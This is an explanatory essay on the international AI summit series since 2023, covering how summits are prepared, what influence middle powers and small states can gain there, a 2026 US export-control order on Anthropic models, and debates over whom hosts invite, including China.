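# International AI summits as a venue for governments seeking a voice in AI policy

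## The summits since 2023 and how summit diplomacy works

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with one another and with the companies and researchers who build it. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since. Switzerland will host in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2028. Each meeting so far has ended with a declaration that governments endorse but that does not legally bind them.

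Most governments that attend have no company in their jurisdiction that builds the most capable AI systems, so they cannot license, inspect or stop the development of those systems. A summit lets them meet the governments and companies that can. Whether this changes anything depends partly on what kind of meeting a summit is.

| Date | Official name | Host | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | The Bletchley Declaration |
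| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-host | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |
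| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland, with the UAE as co-chair | None yet |
| 2028 (planned) | Artificial Intelligence Summit | United Arab Emirates | None yet |

Published dates for the New Delhi summit vary because the leaders met inside a much larger event. The full event ran from 16 to 21 February, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* by NeGD, the Indian government's digital services agency. The declaration's heading gives only 18 and 19 February in the copy posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). As Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, this was also the first of the summits held in the Global South, a diplomatic term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

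The Geneva dates come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Emirati state news agency reported, in Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), that the UAE will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the 2028 summit.

### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. The UK government, which hosted the first summit, defined frontier models in its introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The governments at Bletchley used almost the same words in their declaration, and added narrow systems whose abilities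 could cause comparable harm. Some later documents use "advanced AI" for much the same thing.

The definition of "frontier" AI changes as the technology advances. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it today, so governments cannot permanently settle which systems or companies the term covers.

Few companies build such models because training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, the electricity to power them, enormous quantities of data, and engineers with experience that is hard to find outside a handful of firms. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day at Bletchley, names ten businesses whose leaders met heads of government that day: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Nine were American or American-owned, and Mistral is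 French. The list is only a rough guide to how few such companies there were, because the host chose the names and it omits the Chinese developers, who form the other large group.

The United States and China are therefore the two leading AI powers, since they host the companies and have legal authority over them. In AI policy, a middle power is any other state with real diplomatic or economic weight. By this definition, every host in the table is a middle power, although older diplomatic usage often classed Britain and France as great powers. Some middle powers, such as India and Brazil, are also part of the Global South.

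### The forums that came before

Governments were already negotiating over AI before 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies drew on it for its own principles. France and Canada had started the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative to support responsible AI development that the OECD now hosts. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, had a recommendation on AI ethics with a wider geographical reach. During 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies then chaired by Japan, ran the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) acknowledged all of these efforts and presented the summit as an addition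 to them.

The summits were supposed to add a forum solely for the most capable AI systems. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo written shortly before the Paris meeting, argues that no other forum was dedicated to them. In 2023, the British government wanted the summit to deal with two dangers: people misusing powerful models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and humans losing control of the systems. It preferred to leave misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing bodies and national governments.

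This is a fair description of the forums but less so of the texts, because the Hiroshima code already addressed the same developers. The G7's limitation was its membership, which does not include China, India or South Korea. The source of the argument also matters, because the memo's many co-authors include two Google DeepMind employees and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. Organisers of earlier summits also took part in the workshop behind the memo.

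The description also fits the first two meetings better than the later ones. France organised the Paris summit around five themes, including "innovation and culture" and "the future of work", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). India organised the New Delhi summit around seven, including energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. Velasco and colleagues had recommended that the series keep advanced AI at its core and cover the broader subjects in a second track.

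### What a summit is, and what it lacks

Strictly, a summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, but the word is also used for meetings of ministers. The AI summits have included both. At Seoul, leaders met by video on the first day and digital ministers met in person on the second, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

The AI summits have no founding treaty, formal membership, voting rules or fixed procedure for choosing the next host. They also have no secretariat, the permanent office that in other organisations keeps the records, prepares the meetings and tracks whether members have done what they promised. The United Nations, by contrast, has a charter ratified by its members, a permanent staff and rules for who votes on what. The summits also differ from treaty conferences, where delegates negotiate a text that becomes law for the states that ratify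 it. One such text is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Velasco and colleagues think this looseness helped at the start. Governments gave up no autonomy by attending, and each host could shape the event to suit itself, which kept presidents and prime ministers interested. Summits could also be arranged quickly. Britain announced its summit in June 2023 and held it that November, whereas treaties commonly take years. The looseness causes problems later, because each new host brings a new team and agenda, and nobody is responsible for checking on promises after a summit ends. The memo's modest remedy is a small core staff who would stay on from one summit to the next, and joint planning by the previous, current and next hosts.

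### How a summit is made

The host first appoints a sherpa, the personal representative of a head of state or government who prepares a summit. The term comes from the Himalayan people known for guiding climbers. Other governments appoint their own sherpas or senior officials to deal with the host's. For Bletchley, Britain named two "Prime Minister's Representatives", Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford. They opened talks with countries and AI companies in the first week of September 2023, about eight weeks before the summit. The UK government published its five objectives for the meeting the same week. Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its Delegate for Geneva.

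The host then sends the invitations, and hosts have differed widely on how big a summit should be. The British planned for around 100 participants and received about 150. NeGD counts roughly 600,000 attendees in New Delhi, with delegations from more than 100 countries. Most of those attendees presumably had no part in the negotiations.

Some hosts also set up working groups to prepare for their summits. One for Paris brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups over seven months, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its task was to find points of agreement and to map existing AI governance and its gaps.

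Meanwhile the host circulates a draft declaration and the sherpas bargain over it. Most of this happens out of sight. The European Union leaves a paper trail, however, because the European Commission, its executive, must consult the member states before it endorses a text for the Union as a whole. The documents show how late the drafts can arrive:

- For Bletchley, member states began a written vote on 27 October 2023 and finished on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, as the notice in the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records.
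- For Seoul, the Commission showed member states the drafts on 8 May 2024 and submitted final versions on 13 May. It explained that the organisers had told it only "at a late stage" that there would be documents to sign, according to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024).
- For Paris there was more time. Member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, sent in written comments, and had a revised final text on 4 February, six days before the opening.
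- For New Delhi, a revised draft reached them on 10 February 2026, with blanks where the number and names of the endorsing countries would go. It appears in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

These are the dates when the EU consulted its member states, and the Commission or individual governments may have seen earlier versions. Still, if the EU had less than a week between its first discussion of the Seoul text and the final version, a foreign ministry with one or two officials working on AI would have struggled to get a sentence changed.

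A government with doubts about part of a summit statement can still support the statement. Italy voted for the Paris statement but attached a note reserving its decision on whether to join a new platform for public interest AI, because it had seen too few details. The note appears in the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The wording is largely settled by the time the leaders arrive. EU officials circulated a version of the Paris statement on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, that already used the past tense to report that "We have discussed, at a Summit for the first time" issues of AI and energy (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The leaders' speeches are mostly for the public and for one another. Their presence does provide a deadline and an audience,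 and Velasco and colleagues argue that sherpas use this visibility to extract commitments they could not otherwise get. Leaders also hold private meetings. During the New Delhi summit, for example, India's prime minister discussed technology cooperation with the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi (Indian Prime Minister's Office, *Visit of the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi*).

Finally, the host releases the declaration and the list of governments behind it. Britain did so on the first day at Bletchley. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reported that the Indian technology minister was still gathering signatures as the New Delhi summit was ending. A summit can also produce several texts with different signatories. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministers' statement, according to the Australian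 Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

EU lawyers classify all of these texts as "non-binding instruments". Endorsing one creates no legal duty, so a government that later ignores it faces no court or penalty. Every endorser has to accept the wording, so it tends towards what the most reluctant of them will tolerate. A host that wants to record more can publish a chair's summary on its own authority, which nobody else has to sign. Britain used its summary of the Bletchley summit to record several ideas that were not in the declaration, including a suggestion that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe.

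## What it means for a government to have a voice

A government has a voice in AI policy when it can influence decisions it has no power to make, because those who make them listen to it. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who examined what people do when a company or organisation lets them down in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. They can leave, as a shopper does by changing brands, or stay and complain. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, later described exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. People can do both, and a complaint usually has more influence when the person making it could leave.

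Complaining is often harder than leaving. Organisations sometimes punish their critics. Even when they don't, the time and effort can outweigh what a single member would gain from any improvement, so members often have to join together before complaining makes sense.

For a government dissatisfied with foreign AI, exit means building or buying something else. Officials often call the goal sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing that a country controls itself. But a government can only partly exit, because even if it stops using an American model, other people's use of that model can still affect it, for example when criminals abroad use it to attack the country's hospitals. To reduce that risk at the source, the government has to influence the developer or the state with authority over the developer.

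### Voice, jurisdiction, market power and veto

Jurisdiction is legal authority. The United States can order a company in California to stop offering a model and punish it if it refuses. Market power is the ability to set terms for companies that want a country's customers. The European Union has a lot of it, and its AI Act binds companies that sell AI systems in the Union even if their headquarters are elsewhere. A veto is the power to stop a decision by refusing consent, which each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has.

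Having a voice does not guarantee a government influence over the outcome. A company can hear out a foreign minister and then do what it had already planned without breaking any rule. The AI summits have no voting rules, and no one holds a formal veto. A government that dislikes a declaration can decline to sign it, but the host can still publish it.

In practice these kinds of power overlap. Executives listen more carefully to a government that could also regulate them or close a large market to them.

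### Five steps from attendance to influence

When a minister comes home from a summit and reports that the country "had a voice", this can mean any of five things:

1. Being present. The country had a delegation at the summit, as more than 100 did in New Delhi.
2. Speaking. Its representatives addressed the meeting, or put their concerns to an executive or another government in private.
3. Helping to draft. Its officials got words into or out of a text before the leaders arrived. EU member states had a chance to do this when they sent written comments on the Paris statement.
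4. Setting the agenda. It influenced what the meeting was about. This power belongs mainly to the host, which is how work and culture became themes in Paris and energy efficiency became one in New Delhi.
5. Changing conduct. A developer or a leading power did something that it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release, adding a safeguard or letting foreign experts test a model.

Only changing conduct fully meets the definition of voice, since the other steps are ways of trying to change it. The steps don't have to happen in order. A private conversation could change a company's plans without changing the declaration, and a host could control the whole agenda but still have no effect on what companies plan to do.

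Changed conduct is also the hardest to prove. Attendance, speeches, drafts and programmes leave records, but proving influence requires showing what would have happened otherwise. At Seoul in 2024, for example, AI companies promised to publish and follow frameworks for managing severe risks. A government that had pressed for this could claim to have changed the companies' conduct only if they then did something they had not already intended to do.

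### The case for seeking a seat

*‘The science is here’* (UN News, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned governments in July 2026 that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say they would have in the outcome. Few countries have legal authority over the companies that build frontier AI, but what those companies build affects all the others. A government that has neither this authority nor a market the companies need must persuade those who have such leverage. AI summits are an inexpensive way to reach those people, which gives the government good reason to attend.

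Each of these claims is open to objection.

#### Few countries have authority over the developers

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists and other experts, estimates that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. It also counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions that year, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. The gap in models is smaller than the gap in computing power, partly because "notable" is a broader category than "frontier".

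Companies produced 91% of those models. The panel found that, as a result, private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. A government seeking influence therefore has to reach both the firms and the states that can regulate them.

One objection is that other countries control things the developers need. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the chips themselves. The United Nations panel cites both as examples of a single provider holding at least 80% of the world market for a step in the supply chain. Three companies supply over 60% of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors at great speed, and two of the leading makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. In principle, the Dutch or South Korean government could threaten to hold back supplies.

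That threat would be hard to carry out. Doing so would hurt the government's own leading company first, and it might bring retaliation from the United States, whose technology the chip industry also needs. It would also be a clumsy way to influence AI policy, because a chip shortage slows careful developers as much as careless ones. Supply-chain leverage seems more useful for getting Washington's attention. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supplies of chips and minerals, added the Netherlands and nine other partners that June. Most countries have no comparable position in the supply chain, so the objection does not apply to them.

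#### The effects cross borders

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A developer's decision about safeguards can therefore affect users in dozens of countries. The United Nations panel warns that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also be poorly suited to local habits. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages.

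Still, many effects of AI depend on choices made at home. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results in different institutional settings, though the figures may cover different groups of workers and so don't prove that Danish institutions protected anyone. If the panel is right, a labour minister can probably do more through training and employment law than by attending a summit.

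A government most needs a voice in decisions that developers make before a model reaches the public. These include which dangerous abilities to test for, who sees the results and whether to release the model. Domestic policy in Denmark or Kenya can't settle these questions for a company in San Francisco. According to the panel, even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

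#### Governments without leverage must persuade

The EU is the obvious counterexample, because it can write rules for foreign companies and fine those that break them. Market power has limits, though. As Tanner and colleagues note, the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Rules on sales also work only if the company is free to sell, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could take that freedom away. Few other markets are as valuable as the EU's, so if a small country imposed demanding rules on its own, a developer could stay out of its market.

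Governments can also make bilateral deals with Washington or with the companies. The Trump administration prefers these to decisions by large groups of countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which mentions data centre projects in the UAE and Norway. A bilateral deal still requires persuasion, so the question is whether a summit is the best place for it. A government that can offer capital, cheap electricity or a close military alliance may well do better in private. A summit is more valuable to a government with less to offer, which may struggle to get a private meeting.

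The remaining alternative is exit, through sovereign AI projects. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, reports that some 46 countries are publicly funding about 135 of them. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, also argues that no nation, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone, because each depends on others for some part of what it needs.

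Open-weight models offer a cheaper but partial exit. Anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers, so sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't cut off access. But users can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with the model. A government that relies on open-weight models has a more secure supply, but it still has an interest in how developers test them before release. This fallback may also help it bargain.

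#### Summits make persuasion cheap

A minister at a summit can meet several companies and a dozen governments in two days without arranging a separate visit to each. Executives tend to come when heads of government do. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, which was not one of the AI summits, leaders had lunch with executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI. France also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to join the G7 discussions. The AI summits give far more governments a chance to meet leaders and executives, though attending does not guarantee a meeting.

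One objection is that talking at summits changes nothing. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a commentary published during the New Delhi summit, called the event "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce meaningful international agreement. It also argued that a global agreement had no chance without American and Chinese support. It recommended developing solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings, then using the large summits to spread them.

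This is a good argument against expecting a summit to govern AI, but a weaker one against attending. If a government has no other way to meet a frontier developer's chief executive, even a small chance of influence may justify the trip.

Besides the airfare, a government needs officials who know what to ask for if it is to use the meeting well, and the United Nations panel found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. If a minister asks a company to "take safety seriously", the company will probably say yes politely, but if the minister asks for a particular test, with the results shared before release, the company must either accept or refuse.

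### Britain

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight and technological dynamism. In 2018, they note, a House of Lords committee warned that Britain had to find a realistic role in AI or become a "passive observer". The committee suggested convening international discussions, which Britain eventually did at Bletchley.

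Yet Britain has some jurisdiction. Google DeepMind, one of the main frontier developers, has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate the work it does in Britain. Ritchie and colleagues found that Britain had so far refrained from regulating frontier development. If it did legislate, DeepMind's American parent company might move some of the work abroad, which weakens Britain's power but doesn't remove it. Britain mostly has to rely on voice with the other developers.

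Britain has had some success with AI developers. Its AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested the safeguards on Fable 5 before Anthropic, an American developer, released the model in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The institute is an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. This role goes well beyond giving a speech at a summit, but it is weaker evidence that Britain changed Anthropic's conduct, because the company had its own reasons to want expert testers.

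### The American export-control order of June 2026

Three days after that release, foreign governments learned that a good relationship with a developer gave them little protection. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or a second new model, Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood officials to be worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company disagreed that the problem justified withdrawing the model, but it complied. Because it couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

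The order used American law in a new way. Export controls normally restrict goods, software or technical information that leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. But the models went offline immediately, before any court could rule on the question.

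Hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain had built Fable 5 into their work and lost access to it without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption. An anonymous source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and Britain did not receive one.

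The EU negotiated with Anthropic for weeks to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the EU lost it days later and had to take the matter up with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported. The EU had enough of a voice with the developer to secure the offer, but the developer's own government could overrule the result.

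The G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the order. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had pitched the idea, and CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, warned that it would turn access into a privilege. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported no binding outcome from their lunch with the executives.

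On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to selected American partner organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic worked with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to a wider group that would include international partners.

The people with the power to decide had heard the allies' complaints. The protests made the order more diplomatically damaging for Washington, and the talk of trusted partners suggests that American officials were thinking about foreign access. But there was also pressure at home. American customers had lost the models too, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter against the curbs, and Anthropic was negotiating directly with the Commerce Department. Since those pressures could explain the reversal on their own,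 the episode is poor evidence that the allies changed American conduct.

Many foreign politicians concluded that they needed more control of their own. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the risk of relying on a single AI provider to the 2008 financial crisis. Kerry saw a parallel with 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led to calls for a "European internet" and a search for alternatives to American technology. Thirteen years later, European governments were asking Washington to turn an American model back on. Moving away from American technology is slow, and governments need a voice in the meantime.

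### Small states acting together

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Swiss President Guy Parmelin urged smaller nations to "organise" so that the future of technology would not be "just in a few hands of big powers". BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported the appeal and Switzerland's plan to focus the Geneva summit on international law and common rules.

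A small country can lose more than it gains by speaking up alone, and working with others would deal with that problem. Ten governments could share a few technical experts, agree on a request and send one negotiator to make it. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Those countries would also need help joining these discussions. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider has promised communities with fewer resources help in finding the right forum, so that when they raise their voices they "are actually heard" (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

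A coalition of this kind would still have no legal authority over a frontier developer. If its members adopted the same rules for AI products or bought AI services together, they would start to gain market power, which is harder to ignore than a joint statement. But they would first have to agree on what they want. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. Small states that organised around that priority might use their combined influence to ask for computing power, training and access to models, and leave the safety of those models to the countries that build them.

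## Who is invited and who is left out

The host of a summit decides which governments can attend and so have a chance to persuade others there. It can run the meeting as a club or an open assembly. A club admits only those who bring something the work needs, which in AI might be a frontier company, a large number of researchers or a capable safety institute. An open assembly admits any state that wants to come, as the United Nations does.

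Some groups choose members on political grounds rather than for their AI capability. Velasco and colleagues describe the G7 and the OECD as coalitions of "like-minded countries". China qualifies on capability but not on like-mindedness, so Britain had to choose between the two criteria when deciding whom to invite to its 2023 summit.

Small groups agree more easily because each text must satisfy fewer governments. Eleven participants form 55 pairs, 29 form 406 and 100 form 4,950, and any pair may disagree about a sentence. Governments often negotiate in blocs, so the work grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Negotiators usually handle the extra work by making the wording vaguer.

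A large group speaks for more people. Velasco and colleagues call this advantage legitimacy, by which they mean that people widely recognise the summit as fair, representative and entitled to decide. Legitimacy matters practically as well as morally, because a health ministry that had no part in writing a standard for testing AI models has less reason to adopt it or to trust a company that claims to meet it.

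A capability test for summit invitations is a particular problem for governments that want a voice in AI policy. Governments with the least power over AI companies especially need the chance to persuade them, but the test excludes these governments because they lack that power.

### Bletchley's guest list

The day before the summit, the UK government published a short guest list of 27 governments, seven international organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups. The companies included Alibaba and Tencent from China as well as the American developers. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African governments on it.

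Counts of the countries that took part differ, mostly because some include the host or the EU and others do not. The list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 29 entries: 28 countries, including Britain, plus the EU. Ritchie and colleagues put attendance at 27 countries, probably by leaving out Britain and the EU. Velasco and colleagues count 28 invited participants, leaving out Britain but including the EU. The UK government's official press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), refers in one place to 28 countries including the EU and in another, correctly, to 28 countries "as well as the EU".

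The guest list and the declaration also differ by two countries. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join the declaration until October 2024, and Chile is named in the declaration but was not on the guest list.

The Bletchley summit brought together about one in seven members of the United Nations. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament defended the summit's breadth by noting that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. This is true, but China and India alone account for more than a third of the world's people, so any meeting that includes both will do well on population.

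### The smaller meeting on the second day

Britain invited fewer governments to the second day of its summit than to the first. On 1 November, all the delegations met with companies and researchers to discuss the risks of frontier AI and who should deal with them. On 2 November, a smaller group of leaders met the heads of ten AI companies. According to the UK government, that group consisted of the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. It included no government from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East.

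All 28 countries endorsed a declaration that described the risks and promised cooperation, but the smaller group of leaders and companies discussed the more consequential subject of how governments would test the next generation of models before and after release. Governments outside the group have a great deal to gain from such tests, since the models will reach their citizens too. The leaders acknowledged this and planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be in use, when they could do so safely, and to help developing countries build their own capacity for testing. Governments outside the group might therefore receive some of the results, but they had no part in deciding what to test or what counted as safe to share.

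Velasco and colleagues report that the same 28 invited participants took part in the ministers' day at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and that the same smaller group of leaders met by video. The companies' side was more open than the leaders'. Developers from China and the Middle East joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises on managing severe risks, although no Chinese or Middle Eastern government belonged to the leaders' group.

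### The invitation to China

Britain at first suggested that it would invite only "like-minded" governments, according to Air Street Press, a publication of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. The legal scholar Bradford (2023) wrote that the organisers' biggest decision was whether to invite China or hold a more exclusive meeting of the G7 and other countries that wanted to protect liberal democracy.

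The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed China's invitation in September 2023, during a political row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. The week before, Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, had told the Daily Mail that China was a threat and that engaging with it made Britain look weak. The Independent reported his complaint that the government's attitude "smells of appeasement".

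Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak a week before the summit and asked him to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* sets out her reasons:

- China's government had used technology to oppress its own people, and it saw AI as a means of state control.
- It had a cavalier attitude to international law, so nobody could expect it to keep an agreement.
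- Britain had already decided in 2020 to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, from its 5G networks, and the same caution should apply to the summit.

Air Street Press also objected on tactical grounds, arguing that the democracies had yet to agree among themselves on many of the issues and so had little to gain from including China, a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions. Some of the UK's allies may have objected too. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, an unsigned summary of a news report, names Japan, the United States and the EU as opponents and mentions that China might be limited to policy discussions.

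In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that inviting China might not have been easy but was right, because there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. A week later China endorsed the declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that those who had opposed the invitation and those who had thought China would never agree "were wrong".

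China's role on the second day was less clear. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries. Britain did not list China among the participants in the leaders' meeting, and the Chinese delegate, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui, did not appear in the group photograph. But Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* reported that China's science ministry later said he had attended a meeting that day. China did not back the agreement on testing, and the ministry declined to say why.

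Sunak and Truss were partly arguing about different kinds of meeting. Sunak's case for inviting China is convincing for a discussion of what the risks are, because governments can hardly claim a common understanding of AI risks if one of the two leading AI powers rejects it. Truss's warning that China would not keep its word matters little there, since the declaration contains hardly any specific promises. It matters more for model testing, where governments may exchange information that could help an adversary. Britain's two-day format gave each side some of what it wanted, but the testing agreement covered no Chinese developers, who account for a large part of frontier AI development.

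An expert comment from the University of Oxford credited Britain with creating a continuing forum that included China rather than repeating the G7. China kept attending, and in Paris it launched a new association for AI safety and development with considerable publicity. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes China's delegation to New Delhi as smaller and quieter. One possible reason is that the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday. A host's choice of dates can discourage even invited countries from attending.

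### From 28 countries to more than 100

France invited far more governments. Just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues expected over 90 countries to take part. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, put attendance at "80-plus" governments in *The AI Action Summit*. France also held open calls for ideas, and a week of side events drew thousands of people.

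The New Delhi summit was larger still, with over 20 heads of state and more than 300 exhibitors at the accompanying exhibition. According to Chatham House, Indian officials estimated beforehand that 250,000 people would attend. India's eventual count was more than double that.

| Summit | Countries represented | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28, plus the EU | About 150 representatives |
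| Seoul, 2024 | The same invited group as at Bletchley | Leaders by video, ministers in person |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 80 | Thousands, including side events |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 100 | Roughly 600,000, including exhibition visitors |

From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of countries represented rose about fourfold and attendance about four-thousandfold, because Britain counted people at a conference while India also counted visitors to a fair. A student who tries a chatbot in an exhibition hall does not give her government more influence over AI companies. The number of delegations is a better measure of diplomatic reach, though delegations range from a president with a negotiating team to one junior official.

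Although the summits have grown, a delegation could attend India's and still be left out of the discussions it had come for. India reserved the main day for heads of government, ministers and technology executives, held high-level events behind closed doors and shut the venue to the public for the prime minister's visit.

Before Paris, most countries had no part in this kind of diplomacy. The UN scientific panel's figure of 118 excluded countries dates from 2024, when a UN advisory body counted the states that took part in none of the leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN. About 75 of the UN's 193 members therefore belonged to at least one. The summits have grown since then, and if more than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi, at least 25 or so must have come from the excluded group. They may only have attended, however, which is the weakest form of participation. CADE's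 *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the UN's own dialogue on AI drew 163 country delegations in July 2026, so the summits are still well short of an open assembly.

### Civil society's complaints

Charities, trade unions and rights groups also want a place at the summits. They can't vote or sign a declaration, but they often know about harms that neither ministers nor companies are keen to raise. They can also help a government with few AI specialists work out what to ask for.

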